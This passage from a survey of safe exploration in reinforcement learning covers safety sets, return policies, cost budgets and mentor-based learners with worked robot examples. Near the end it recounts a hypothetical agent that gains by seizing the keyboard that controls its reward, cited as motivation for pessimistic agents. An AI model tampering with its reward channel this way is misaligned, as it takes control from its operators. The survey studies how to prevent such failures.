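Smoothness suits hazards that develop gradually, such as a slope that gets steeper. Measurements on flat ground don't show that a cliff edge is near. Wachi and colleagues say that they do not focus on hazards that are simply present or absent, such as rocks and cliffs.

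### Cheaper estimates

Exact calculation with a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, from September 2026, introduces an algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, that avoids this growth in computing time. The algorithm estimates a state's safety value as a weighted average of all measurements within a fixed distance λ. A new measurement affects only the averages of nearby states, so an update takes the same time however many measurements the agent already has.

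The margin of uncertainty is Lλ plus a term for measurement noise. More data reduces the noise term but not Lλ, because some measurements in the average come from neighbouring states. Lλ also limits the guarantee on reward. With the paper's settings (L = 0.08, λ = 1 and a discount of 0.99), the policy may fall short of the best safe one by slightly more than 16, out of a maximum total discounted reward of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

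The paper compares CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP, Wachi and Sui's 2020 algorithm. SNO-MDP expands its safe set using Gaussian processes and then maximises reward within it. On Mars terrain, CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP, and its final policy had a higher average reward (0.981 against 0.567). SNO-MDP entered an unsafe state once and CoLSAFE-MDP never did.

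The difference in speed follows from the design, but the other results are less certain. The paper reports 1,979 certified states for CoLSAFE-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP, but the terrain was a 40 × 40 grid with 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 can't be the number of different safe states. The tested version of SNO-MDP also stops expanding its safe set early, once its best plan leads back into that set, so a smaller set is partly intentional. The Mars test used the same L as an earlier test on random grids, and the paper does not check this value against the terrain. A run without violations is encouraging, but an L that is too small can go unnoticed until the agent reaches a place where the ground changes faster.

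### When the agent may slip

These Gaussian-process methods and CoLSAFE-MDP assume that a move always ends where the agent intends. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* that a rover can skid on loose ground. Their agent knows the probability of landing in each state but not the safety values. In the version for grids, it makes a move only if every state where it might land is certified and has a way back that allows for further slips.

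In 80 trials across eight simulated landscapes, each move had a 35% chance of going as planned and otherwise ended in one of two diagonal cells. The agent reached its goal every time without entering an unsafe state. A baseline that assumed every move would go as planned reached the goal in 35% of trials and entered unsafe states in the other 65%.

When positions are continuous, checking every possible landing place is impractical. The agent instead uses an approximate formula for the safety of the whole spread of landing places, and gives up the guarantee that it can return. Over 425 runs, 6.8% ended in a violation, compared with 49.8% for the baseline. One version reduced the safety margin by 1% each time the agent had nowhere left to explore. This raised its success rate from 70% to 88%, and its violation rate to 9.9%. In these runs the agent knew the size of the noise almost exactly,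 which it might not on a real surface.

The same approach worked for a simulated robot arm that had to push past objects of unknown weight without tipping them over. With the larger of two settings for the assumed randomness, the arm succeeded in 76% of 55 trials and never tipped an object too far. With the smaller setting, it succeeded in 82% but tipped an object too far in 3.6%.

### Smooth transitions

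Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the transitions themselves are smooth. Their agent does not know where an untried action leads, but it knows that an action taken in the same state always has the same outcome, and that the same action in two states a distance d apart has outcomes at most L_s × d apart. A second constant similarly limits how far apart the outcomes of similar actions in the same state can be.

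Each transition the agent has observed limits where an untried one can lead, and the agent combines all of these limits. If every remaining possibility lies in its safe set, the agent can take the action with no probability of failure, as long as the constants are large enough.

In one simulation, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is clear between −3 and 3. Beyond that it gets muddier, and at −9 and 9 the robot can't move at all. The correct L_s is 3. Suppose the robot has jumped 3 units to the left from position 3 and landed at 0. Position 4 is 1 unit from position 3, so the same jump from there must end within 3 × 1 = 3 units of 0. That is all clear ground, so the robot can certify position 4 before going there. If the designer had set L_s to 0.5, the robot would have certified everything up to position 9, which is 6 units from position 3, because 0.5 × 6 = 3. It could then have got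 stuck at 9 permanently.

A valid constant does not always exist. In a second simulation, the ground gets steeper without limit, so Bıyık and colleagues use a value that holds only near the centre. Both simulations are one-dimensional. The agent has to explore the edge of the safe set because it does not extrapolate from its data, and the number of states at that edge grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

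### Unknown transitions and unknown harm

The methods differ in what the agent has to learn.

| Method | Where actions lead | Which states are safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roderick and colleagues | unknown, random | immediate danger known, later danger unknown |
| Bıyık and colleagues | unknown, not random | unknown; safe means that the agent can return |
| Turchetta and colleagues | known, not random | unknown |
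| Wachi and colleagues | known, not random | unknown |
| SNO-MDP and CoLSAFE-MDP | known, not random | unknown |
| Shinde and colleagues | known, random | unknown |

Only the first two can make an unknown pair count as known for an exit limit. In the others, the agent knows every transition from the start, so its exit probability is always zero and an exit limit would not restrict it. These methods instead protect the agent with safety measurements, and the robot in the corridor has no sensor to take them.

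An analogy could help the robot, but it would also remove some protection. Suppose the robot has already worked in another building with an identical door and room, and the designer sets Δ to 0. The new door then counts as known from the first shift, so the robot opens it on every first arrival at the lobby. It earns the optimal reward immediately, without the 2,000 shifts of learning it would need under κ = 0.05.

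If only the new door causes damage, for instance because it has a sharp edge, the robot suffers about 30 more incidents in its first 10,000 shifts than it would under the same exit limit without the analogy. The analogy is correct about where the door leads, but it doesn't cover damage that leaves the transitions unchanged. A designer who uses analogies with an exit limit therefore has to judge both whether the two pairs lead to equivalent places and whether they are equally harmful. If no known door resembles the new one, the robot can find out what is behind it only by going in.

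## Can a learner enter unknown states and return safely?

An exit limit restricts how often an agent leaves the known set, but not what happens afterwards. Another approach lets the agent leave if it can probably get back. The agent then needs a policy for returning to known or safe states, called a return policy.

The robot has not needed a way back so far, because each shift starts in the corridor no matter where the last one ended. Suppose it now works without resets and has to find its own way out of the room behind the door. It assigns an 80% probability to the door opening from the inside and a 20% probability to the door locking permanently behind it.

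### The chance of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the probability of being able to return. The agent starts in a home state and follows an exploration policy until, at some random moment, it receives an order to come back. It then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy satisfies

E[probability of reaching home from s_T] ≥ δ,

where s_T is the state in which the order finds the agent. A high δ is therefore strict, unlike the failure probability δ in earlier guarantees. The average covers the timing of the order, the random outcomes and the agent's uncertainty about the task. Moldovan and Abbeel represent this uncertainty as a belief, which assigns a probability to each MDP the agent considers possible. A helicopter that follows a δ-safe policy can land safely with probability δ whenever the experimenter ends the flight.

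If the robot enters the room and waits there for the order, it gets home with probability 0.8. It is allowed to do this at δ = 0.8 but not at δ = 0.9. An exit limit would restrict use of the door in the same way whatever the robot believed about the lock.

The robot needs 100 passages to make the door known, and the total risk depends on the kind of uncertainty, even when the risk of a single trip is the same. If the lock either always works from the inside or never does, the chance of completing all 100 passages is the same as the chance of completing the first, 80%. If the door instead jams at random on one passage in five, that chance is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion.

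Moldovan and Abbeel show by counterexample that simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of safe states is not enough, because two policies can pass through the same state with only one ending in a trap. It is also not enough for a return policy to exist in every possible MDP, because the agent may not know which one to follow. For example, the way home might be either up or left, with equal probability, and the wrong choice might be fatal.

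### Why safe trips are hard to check

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that finding δ-safe policies is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be assigned true and false values so that every clause in a list has at least one true term out of three.

In the proof, the way home has one stage for each clause in the list. Each stage has three rooms, one for each term in the clause, and the agent can leave a room only if its term is true. The agent does not know the values of the variables and considers all combinations equally likely. It has some chance of getting home if and only if a single combination lets it leave at least one room at every stage, which means that the combination satisfies every clause. The agent must therefore solve the 3SAT problem to find out whether a trip has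 any chance of a safe return.

In this construction the agent can also stay at home, which is always safe. The proof therefore shows that checking a particular trip is hard, although the theorem is stated in terms of whether any δ-safe policy exists. The difficulty comes from beliefs that link distant parts of the task, since one variable can control rooms at many stages. Dropping these links would stop the agent from learning about a place before going there.

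### Replacing a belief with one corrected model

Planning in an MDP whose transition probabilities are averaged over the belief is simpler, but it overestimates the robot's chance of getting out. In the averaged model, each attempt to open the door from the inside succeeds with probability 0.8, and the robot can try again after a failure, so the model predicts that it will always get out eventually. In reality, if the first attempt fails, all the others will too.

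Moldovan and Abbeel keep the averaged model but subtract a penalty each time the agent takes an uncertain pair. If P is the unknown true distribution and p its average under the belief, the penalty is

½ E[Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)|],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. This is half the average L1 distance between the two distributions. The chance of getting home from any state lies between 0 and 1, so using p instead of P at one step can overstate that chance by at most this amount on average. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that, for every policy, the corrected value is never higher than the true chance of return.

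For the robot's door, the penalty is 0.32 per attempt. The averaged model predicts 1.25 attempts, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the estimated chance of return is 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the method estimates the risk of getting stuck as 0.4, twice its true value of 0.2. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their experiments. If the true chance of return were 0.5, the estimate would be zero.

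With this correction, the agent can solve the problem in two steps. It first finds the best return policy and a lower bound on the chance of getting home from each state. It then considers the exploration policies whose estimated chance of return is at least δ and picks the one with the highest reward, including a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Both steps are linear programs of the kind used for the exit limit. The second usually gives a random policy, which in practice sometimes made the agent wander back and forth. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore have the agent take the safest action that the policy might choose.

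After every step, the agent updates its belief, treats its current position as the new home, and plans again. The safety level therefore applies to each plan separately. At δ = 0.98, an agent can accept a 2% risk of not getting back in one plan and another 2% in the next, and the theorem does not limit the total risk.

### Craters on Mars

The first experiments used grids in which every square had a height from 1 to 5. The agent could always move down but could climb only one level at a time, and it saw the heights of neighbouring squares. A version of R-max adapted to this task jumped into pits and got stuck. The safe agent first looked for a way back, and it uncovered a larger share of the map on randomly generated grids.

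A second experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 50 × 100 squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°. The table shows how much each agent reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

| Exploration | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
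| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The agent with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. An agent that applied δ = 0.98 to the averaged model, without the penalty, did just as badly. Among the safe agents, those that accepted more risk learned more. No plan could meet δ = 1, so even the most cautious rover had to accept some risk of not getting back.

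### What a return does not protect

An agent that can return may still do harm on the way. The robot can walk back to the corridor despite the damage behind the door, so a δ-safe policy could send it through the door every day. Turchetta and colleagues set a stricter condition by requiring a safe route back. To check it, their agent starts with a set of safe states, adds every safe state from which it can reach the set in one action, and repeats this until it finds no more.

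A return requirement can also rule out harmless actions. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that an irreversible change doesn't matter if the new situation is as rewarding as the old one. Its example is stirring cream into coffee, which is irreversible but may be what someone wants.

In their 2011 workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel propose two definitions of safety besides the ability to return. One requires the expected reward to stay above a minimum, which would suit a chemical plant that has to cover its costs while its operators adjust the process. The other requires the agent to stay within a set of states that an expert has marked as safe. For a helicopter, these could be the speeds, positions and angles from which it would land safely if someone shut off the controls.

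The 2012 paper extends the last definition to state-action pairs and limits the probability of leaving the set. If the set contains all known pairs, this is an exit limit. The same program can include several limits, so a designer can restrict both how often the robot opens the door and how likely it is to get stuck. If the robot opens the door in 5% of episodes, and the door jams at random on one passage in five, the robot gets stuck in 1% of episodes.

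For systems with continuous states, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) adds a time limit to the return. The agent must always have a backup policy that, with probability at least 1 − ε, takes it within N steps to a region where it can stay safely.

### Explore, exploit or escape

E4, Bossens and Bishop's extension of E3, limits the cost of a trip instead of the chance of getting stuck. Each action has an average cost between 0 and c_max. At every step, the expected sum of future costs, discounted by a factor γ per step, must be at most a budget d. The algorithm is for agents that never restart.

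Like E3, E4 classifies whole states rather than pairs as known or unknown. From a known state, the agent proceeds as follows.

1. It computes an exploitation policy, which earns the most reward within the known states, and an exploration policy, which has the best chance of reaching an unknown state. Both must keep their estimated cost 2ε below the budget for known states, to allow for errors in the estimates and for costs beyond the planning horizon of T steps.
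2. It follows one of these policies for up to T steps. If it reaches an unknown state, it stops and computes a return policy.
3. It takes the least-tried action in each state, as E3 does, which Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering.
4. Before each further step, it adds the cost of the trip so far to the worst-case cost of returning from wherever its next action might lead. When the sum comes within c_max of the budget for unknown states, it stops wandering and follows the return policy.
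5. Back among the known states, it spends T steps on a low-cost policy, such as staying where it is, before it sets out again.

The agent chooses between exploring and exploiting based on a constrained version of the explore-or-exploit lemma. Either some policy that meets the budget within the known states is within ε of the best T-step policy that meets it in the full task, or some policy that meets the budget reaches an unknown state with probability above ε/G, where G is the largest possible total reward. Because the agent doesn't know the best possible reward, it explores while its chance of reaching an unknown state seems to be above ε/G, then exploits.

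The number of visits needed to make a state known grows as (STG/ε)⁴, where S is the number of states and G now also covers the largest possible total cost. Bossens and Bishop also give a formula with explicit constants, which requires about 2.5 quintillion visits per state for 10 states, 2 actions, a discount of 0.9, rewards and costs of at most 1, ε = 1 and a failure probability of 0.05. They suggest starting with a large ε and reducing it later, and they recommend E4 mainly for tasks with few states.

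### The worst-case way back

In step 4, the agent has to predict the cost of returning through states it barely knows, so it assumes that every step there costs c_max. Like He and Parker's learner, it also keeps a set of plausible transition probabilities, called an uncertainty set, and plans for the member that gives the return the highest expected cost. If the set contains the true probabilities, the actual expected cost cannot exceed this prediction.

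The agent must also divide its budget so that the combined cost of a trip's parts never exceeds d. In one of Bossens and Bishop's examples, the total budget is 25, c_max is 1 and γ is 0.98. The agent can get from any state to any other in at most three steps on average. It may use 12 on a trip through known states and 5 on each low-cost phase. In the worst case this leaves 4 for the unknown states, enough for three steps back and one step of wandering.

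The agent usually has more budget left, because it sets the budget for unknown states only when it arrives there and knows the cost it has already incurred. In the example, it has incurred a cost of 5.5 over its last nine steps, which leaves about 18, enough for more than 20 steps at the maximum cost. If every trip allowed only one step of wandering, the agent would need a separate trip for each visit needed to make a state known.

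### What the theorem guarantees

Bossens and Bishop prove two results. With probability at least 1 − δ, E4 finds a policy that meets the budget and earns within ε of the best policy that does, after a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the task. During learning, its expected future cost stays within d with probability at least

1 − (UAδ_ψ + δ),

where U is the number of unknown states, A is the number of actions, and δ_ψ is the chance that the uncertainty set misses the truth for a given pair. With 91 unknown states and 5 actions, there are 455 pairs. To keep UAδ_ψ below 0.05, the uncertainty set for each pair must contain the truth with a probability of about 99.99%.

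The result on reward also assumes that the agent's stricter internal budgets reduce the best attainable reward by at most ε. This assumption is easy to violate. In the example, the agent can use only 12 of its budget of 25 on a trip through known states.

The budget does not limit total harm over the agent's life. With γ = 0.98, an agent that incurs a cost of 0.5 at every step forever has an expected discounted cost of exactly 25, so it always meets the budget. The budget also limits only the average cost, so a single run can exceed it. According to one of the lemmas, the agent spends at most a fixed number of steps in unknown states, but a limit on average cost does not rule out an occasional longer stay.

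For users who care about individual runs, Bossens and Bishop suggest lowering the budget by three standard deviations of the cost. If costs follow a normal distribution, about one run in 1,000 will then exceed the original budget. Without that assumption, the guarantee is only that the chance of exceeding it is at most one in ten. They describe an overrun as dangerous but usually not catastrophic, and say that tasks where every overrun is catastrophic would need a different algorithm.

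### A trap breaks the guarantee

The theorem depends on four main assumptions. Rewards and costs must have known upper limits, which is reasonable when they represent quantities such as money, energy or force. The task must have a finite diameter, which is the largest average number of steps the agent needs to travel from one state to another by the best route. The uncertainty set must contain the true transition probabilities. Some policy must be able to return within the budget even under the worst probabilities in that set.

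A finite diameter rules out traps because it combines the ergodicity assumption with a limit on travel time. That limit is tight for E4 because the budget for unknown states must cover at least one more step than the diameter.

If an unknown state may be a trap, the worst-case calculation has no solution. In Bossens and Bishop's example, an agent that incurs the maximum cost forever has an expected discounted cost of 50, twice the budget, so no return policy can meet the limit. But the agent computes its return policy only after entering the unknown state, so it would already be inside when it found that no policy qualifies. Before leaving, Moldovan and Abbeel's agent estimates its chance of getting home, so it could stay out.

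If the uncertainty set wrongly excludes the trap, the forecast looks acceptable and the agent explores until it is time to return, which it may then be unable to do. This could happen to the robot if its designer had assumed that every door opens from both sides.

An agent can't use its own data to rule out that an unvisited state is a trap, because it has no data from that state. Even after several visits, the usual statistical bounds exclude very little. In a task with 100 states and 5 actions, an agent has to try an action about 40 times before the standard L1 bound excludes any transition probabilities. Until then, the agent can't rule out staying in the same state forever.

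### Knowledge from an expert

Bossens and Bishop acknowledge this problem and propose narrowing the uncertainty set with prior knowledge. A designer can give the agent initial beliefs about each transition, or describe all transitions as mixtures of a few common patterns, so that data about one state-action pair also informs the others. An expert can also write several simple models of the actions' effects, each valid in some part of the task, and the agent can discard those that don't fit its recent experience.

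They illustrate the last option with a 10 × 10 grid surrounded by walls. The agent gets a penalty of 1 for hitting a wall, and each action fails with probability 0.05. At first the agent knows only nine squares along the south wall. The expert knows how moves work and that opposite walls are at least five steps apart, but not where the north and east walls are. The expert also assumes that actions fail at most 10% of the time. With a budget of 5 for unknown states, the agent wanders for a few steps, goes back, and then stays in place for a while. As it learns where the walls are, it can wander for longer.

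The example does not meet the theorem's conditions, because crossing the grid from corner to corner takes at least 18 steps and the budget is only 5. Bossens and Bishop say that the diameter requirement can be relaxed when moves are reversible, because an agent that has taken three steps out needs only about three to get back. This is plausible for an open grid, where the expert already knows that there are no traps.

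### Untested returns

Bossens and Bishop give proofs, worked examples and pseudocode but report no experiments, and they leave part of the computation open. The theorem requires a method that finds the best policy for each worst-case problem in polynomial time. Their linear program ignores uncertainty about transitions, and they leave a full analysis of their dynamic programming methods to later work. Their third option is a gradient method. Earlier theory guarantees only that it finds a locally best policy, though they argue from results on very large neural networks that it can find the best policy overall.

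Tests of other algorithms show that a return policy can fail, and that its success depends on where the agent starts using it. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot survived 91.3% of its recovery attempts after one form of training and 70.4% after another. It used the same recovery policy both times, but survived less often after the second form of training because it left the safe region in places where that policy worked less well. Practising such recoveries on a real machine is risky, so *SEVI* (2026) trains its recovery policy on recordings of people steering a robot out of states close to failure.

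## Can a mentor take over where the learner's knowledge ends?

A return policy can't bring the robot back through a door that has locked behind it. But the robot may be able to call on someone who knows the building. Researchers call such a person, or any policy the designer already trusts, a mentor. The mentor decides in the lobby whether to turn back or go through the door, and the robot records what happens. The robot's known set can then grow even if its own exit probability is zero.

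How much this helps depends on what the mentor knows. If the mentor knows no more than the robot and makes the 100 passages on its behalf, the door still damages the robot ten times on average. A mentor who knows about the damage keeps the door shut, and the robot can learn from that choice without being damaged.

In a simple MDP, it may be enough for an agent to take only actions that the mentor has already taken in the same state (Cohen and Hutter, 2020, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*). In a complex environment, however, an agent hardly ever sees the same state twice, and an action that was safe before may no longer be safe.

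### Why experience alone is not enough

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two tasks to show why an agent needs outside knowledge. In both, the agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and it has two actions, *a* and *b*. In the first task, *a* keeps it there and *b* moves it to a state where it gets no reward from then on. In the second task, the actions are swapped. If the agent doesn't know which task it faces and chooses *a* first with probability *p*, it loses almost all the available reward with probability 1 − *p* in the first task and *p* in the second. In at least one of the tasks, it therefore loses about half the available reward or more on average, and it can't use what it learns to recover.

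Kosoy defines traps by their effect on long-run reward. Let V(s, γ) be the highest expected discounted reward from state s, multiplied by 1 − γ so that it lies between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, early rewards matter less, and V(s, γ) approaches a limit, V⁰(s). Q⁰(s, a) is the corresponding limit when the agent takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. An action is safe if Q⁰(s, a) = V⁰(s). A detour is safe because the reward lost to it becomes negligible in the limit, but an action that risks a permanent loss is not.

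Under this definition, a room that locks behind the robot but gives a reward of 1 per step forever is not a trap, and neither is damage that doesn't affect the reward.

### Asking until a step is known to be safe

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act for itself at each step or delegate to an adviser, Kosoy's term for the mentor. The adviser must never take an unsafe action, and in every state it must have a probability above ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. The agent has N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes the transitions of a finite MDP and how the adviser behaves in it.

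At regular intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, η. Before each action, the agent checks the remaining hypotheses and delegates to the adviser if, under at least one of them, the adviser would never take that action.

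Suppose the robot works without resets and has two equally likely hypotheses about the door. Under the first, the door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the adviser goes through it with probability 0.1 each time the robot asks. Under the second, it leads to a cupboard that gives no reward and locks permanently, so the adviser never goes through. When the robot draws the first hypothesis, its plan is to use the door, but it has to ask first. If the adviser goes through once, the robot can rule out the cupboard and use the door without asking. Each time the adviser turns back, the first hypothesis becomes less likely, and with η = 0.01 the robot stops asking after the adviser has turned back 44 times. If the first hypothesis is true, there is a 1% chance that the adviser turns back that many times in a row.

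An adviser who refuses because of the damage would lead the robot to the same conclusion. Such an adviser breaks Kosoy's second condition, since going through the door maximizes reward, but the robot still avoids the damage.

Kosoy proves that the agent's average loss compared with the optimal policy shrinks at least as fast as (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. If it grows by a factor of 10,000, the bound on the loss falls to a tenth and the number of delegations grows about tenfold. But with ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound is too loose to be useful until the agent plans about 28 million steps ahead, even ignoring a constant factor.

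### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter's agent starts with a countable set of world models, which can be infinite and need not consist of MDPs. Each model predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history, and the agent updates the models' probabilities as it gathers data. The main assumptions are that the true world is in this set and that the mentor's policy is in a second countable set. Actual rewards must also stay above some positive minimum.

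The agent ranks the world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a chosen level, β. For example, if four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04 and β is 0.95, it keeps the first three. For each policy, it then considers the lowest expected reward under any of these models, and it looks for the policy for which this reward is highest. That policy's worst-case reward is called the pessimistic value.

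Such an agent would rarely try anything new by itself, so it relies on the mentor to explore. At each step, it draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. The mentor chooses the action if the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor approaches zero. The agent may still ask infinitely many times, just as a robot with exit limits of 0.05/i would exit infinitely many times.

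The agent can also do better than the mentor. Suppose heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives a reward of 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. Whatever the value of β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. The theorem that asymptotically optimal agents must try everything doesn't apply to this agent, because it doesn't have to become optimal in every environment.

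The reward guarantee compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current position, so the agent can satisfy it despite earlier mistakes. Cohen and Hutter therefore prove safety separately.

### Events without precedent

In the safety theorem, an event is any set of histories that end in an action. Someone trying a state-action pair for the first time is one such event, so the theorem covers unknown transitions when a single visit makes a pair known. It also covers events that depend on a long sequence of actions or on states that never recur. The designer only has to limit how much computation it takes to recognise the event, and doesn't have to describe it.

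For any event E within that limit, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial probability of the false world model that matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever.

Until E happens, the false model fits the data exactly as well as the true one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. As long as the agent keeps the false model in its set, causing E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or, if every option has a value of zero, defers to the mentor. This protection can fail only if the true model's probability falls so low that the false model drops out of the set. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/c of its initial value is at most 1/c.

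If w is 0.001 and the designer accepts a 1% risk over the agent's whole life, β has to be 0.99999. More complicated events usually have a smaller w and need a β even closer to 1.

The theorem resembles a lifetime exit limit, except that the mentor can still extend the agent's knowledge. After the mentor opens the door once, opening it is no longer unprecedented, but opening it a second time still is. If β is high enough that the agent also keeps the false model for the second opening, it waits for another demonstration. Raising β can therefore have a similar effect to raising the visit threshold m.

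A related result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action the mentor would never take, provided such actions are easy enough to recognise. If the mentor avoids the door because of the damage, the robot will probably avoid it too, even though the damage doesn't affect its reward.

The theorem covers only actions that cause an event immediately. An action that makes E likely later is also an event, but recognising it may take more computation than the limit allows, as the paper's first author, michaelcohen (2020), notes in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI alignment research.

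### Can the agent be safe and useful?

Nobody can run this agent as defined, because with a set of models large enough for a complex world, it would have to update its beliefs about infinitely many programs and compare every policy under the worst of them. michaelcohen suggests approximating it with an adversary that looks for a simple world model that fits past observations but in which the agent's plan turns out badly. Cohen later tried pessimistic reinforcement learning in practice with Gaussian processes and called it "tricky" in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

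Some difficulties would remain even with unlimited computing power. Commenting on michaelcohen's post, Rohin Shah doubts that a method that ignores human values can both rule out all catastrophes and be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. In the post, michaelcohen concedes that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never do much better than its mentor.

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent could still be useful. People often miss patterns in their surroundings that are 99% likely to be real, and an agent with β = 0.99 could use them. But the safety theorem may require a β far above 0.99, so this doesn't answer Shah's objection.

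The post argues that a lower β could prevent one danger. Suppose the agent can't tell whether its reward depends on its operators' satisfaction or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. If only the keyboard matters, the agent could gain by seizing it. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would expect seizing it to leave the operators dissatisfied and, in the worst case, to earn little reward. Cohen and Hutter offer this as a motivation for pessimism and don't claim to have settled the matter.

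### When any step could be the last

The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) doesn't use beliefs about possible worlds. On each of T steps, it receives an input x and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who demonstrates one. The payoff μ of an action is the chance that it avoids catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet, so the product of all T payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

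Small risks add up over many steps, so Plaut and colleagues want the total gap between the mentor's product and the agent's to approach zero as T grows, not just the average gap per step.

To know when to ask, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any other input x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

Both payoffs on the left are for situation x, the first for the mentor's action there and the second for the action the mentor would take in x′. Suppose the robot works in many buildings and describes each door by its weight, with L = 0.001 per kilogram. If the mentor opens a 40 kg door, the robot can open a 43 kg door, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most 0.003 lower than if it had asked the mentor.

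This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, if an algorithm asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero as the number of steps, T, grows, it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never causes one. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and the learner gets no information about the other sections by asking in one.

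For example, with L = 1, a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent has to guess there. It guesses wrong about half the time, and a wrong action causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of surviving all million steps is at most about 1 in 77,000. Local generalisation makes the risk smaller as the sections get narrower. With a million sections, the agent would survive with a probability of at least 0.61 even if it guessed wrong every time.

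### Learning what the mentor would do

The impossibility result allows the mentor's policy to change arbitrarily from one section to the next. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result when the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which means a good learner makes only a limited number of mistakes even if an adversary chooses the inputs. The other is a finite VC dimension, a weaker limit on the variety of policies in the class, combined with inputs that are not too concentrated in any small region.

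The agent predicts the mentor's action by weighting the policies in the class. It asks the mentor at random moments and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor demonstrated the predicted action. The predictions limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the risk of each one. As T grows, both the share of steps on which the agent asks and its total extra chance of catastrophe approach zero.

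*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to MDPs with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. It compares the total rewards of an agent and a mentor who start from the same state and follow separate paths, so an agent that falls into a trap is still compared with a mentor who avoided it.

Local generalisation must now hold for the transitions too, so that copying the mentor's action from a similar state changes the next state's probabilities only slightly. If the agent's choices rarely change where it goes, its path stays statistically close to the mentor's. One deviation can reduce the reward on all remaining steps, so the total loss is at most about T times the total probability of deviating. Because that probability approaches zero, the average loss per step does too.

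The number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The table ignores constants and other factors.

| Dimensions n | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

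Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Representing the class of policies can take a lot of computation, and the agent needs exact distances to earlier states. The distances must also reflect risk. If the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are not similar, although their sizes nearly match. Something has to supply distances based on a suitable encoding of the states, though the agent doesn't need to know how to encode them.

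### What the mentor must know

| | Cohen and Hutter | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the mentor must do | Follow some policy in the agent's set | Never take an unsafe action, and sometimes take an optimal one | Follow a policy from a known, learnable class that satisfies local generalisation |
| How often the agent asks | With a probability that approaches zero, at no stated rate | About (1 − γ)^(−1/4) times | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times |
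| Reward compared with the mentor's | Eventually at least as high | Close to optimal, even if the mentor's is not | Nearly as high on average |
| If the mentor causes a catastrophe | The agent may repeat it | The guarantee no longer applies | The guarantee counts it as the mentor's performance |

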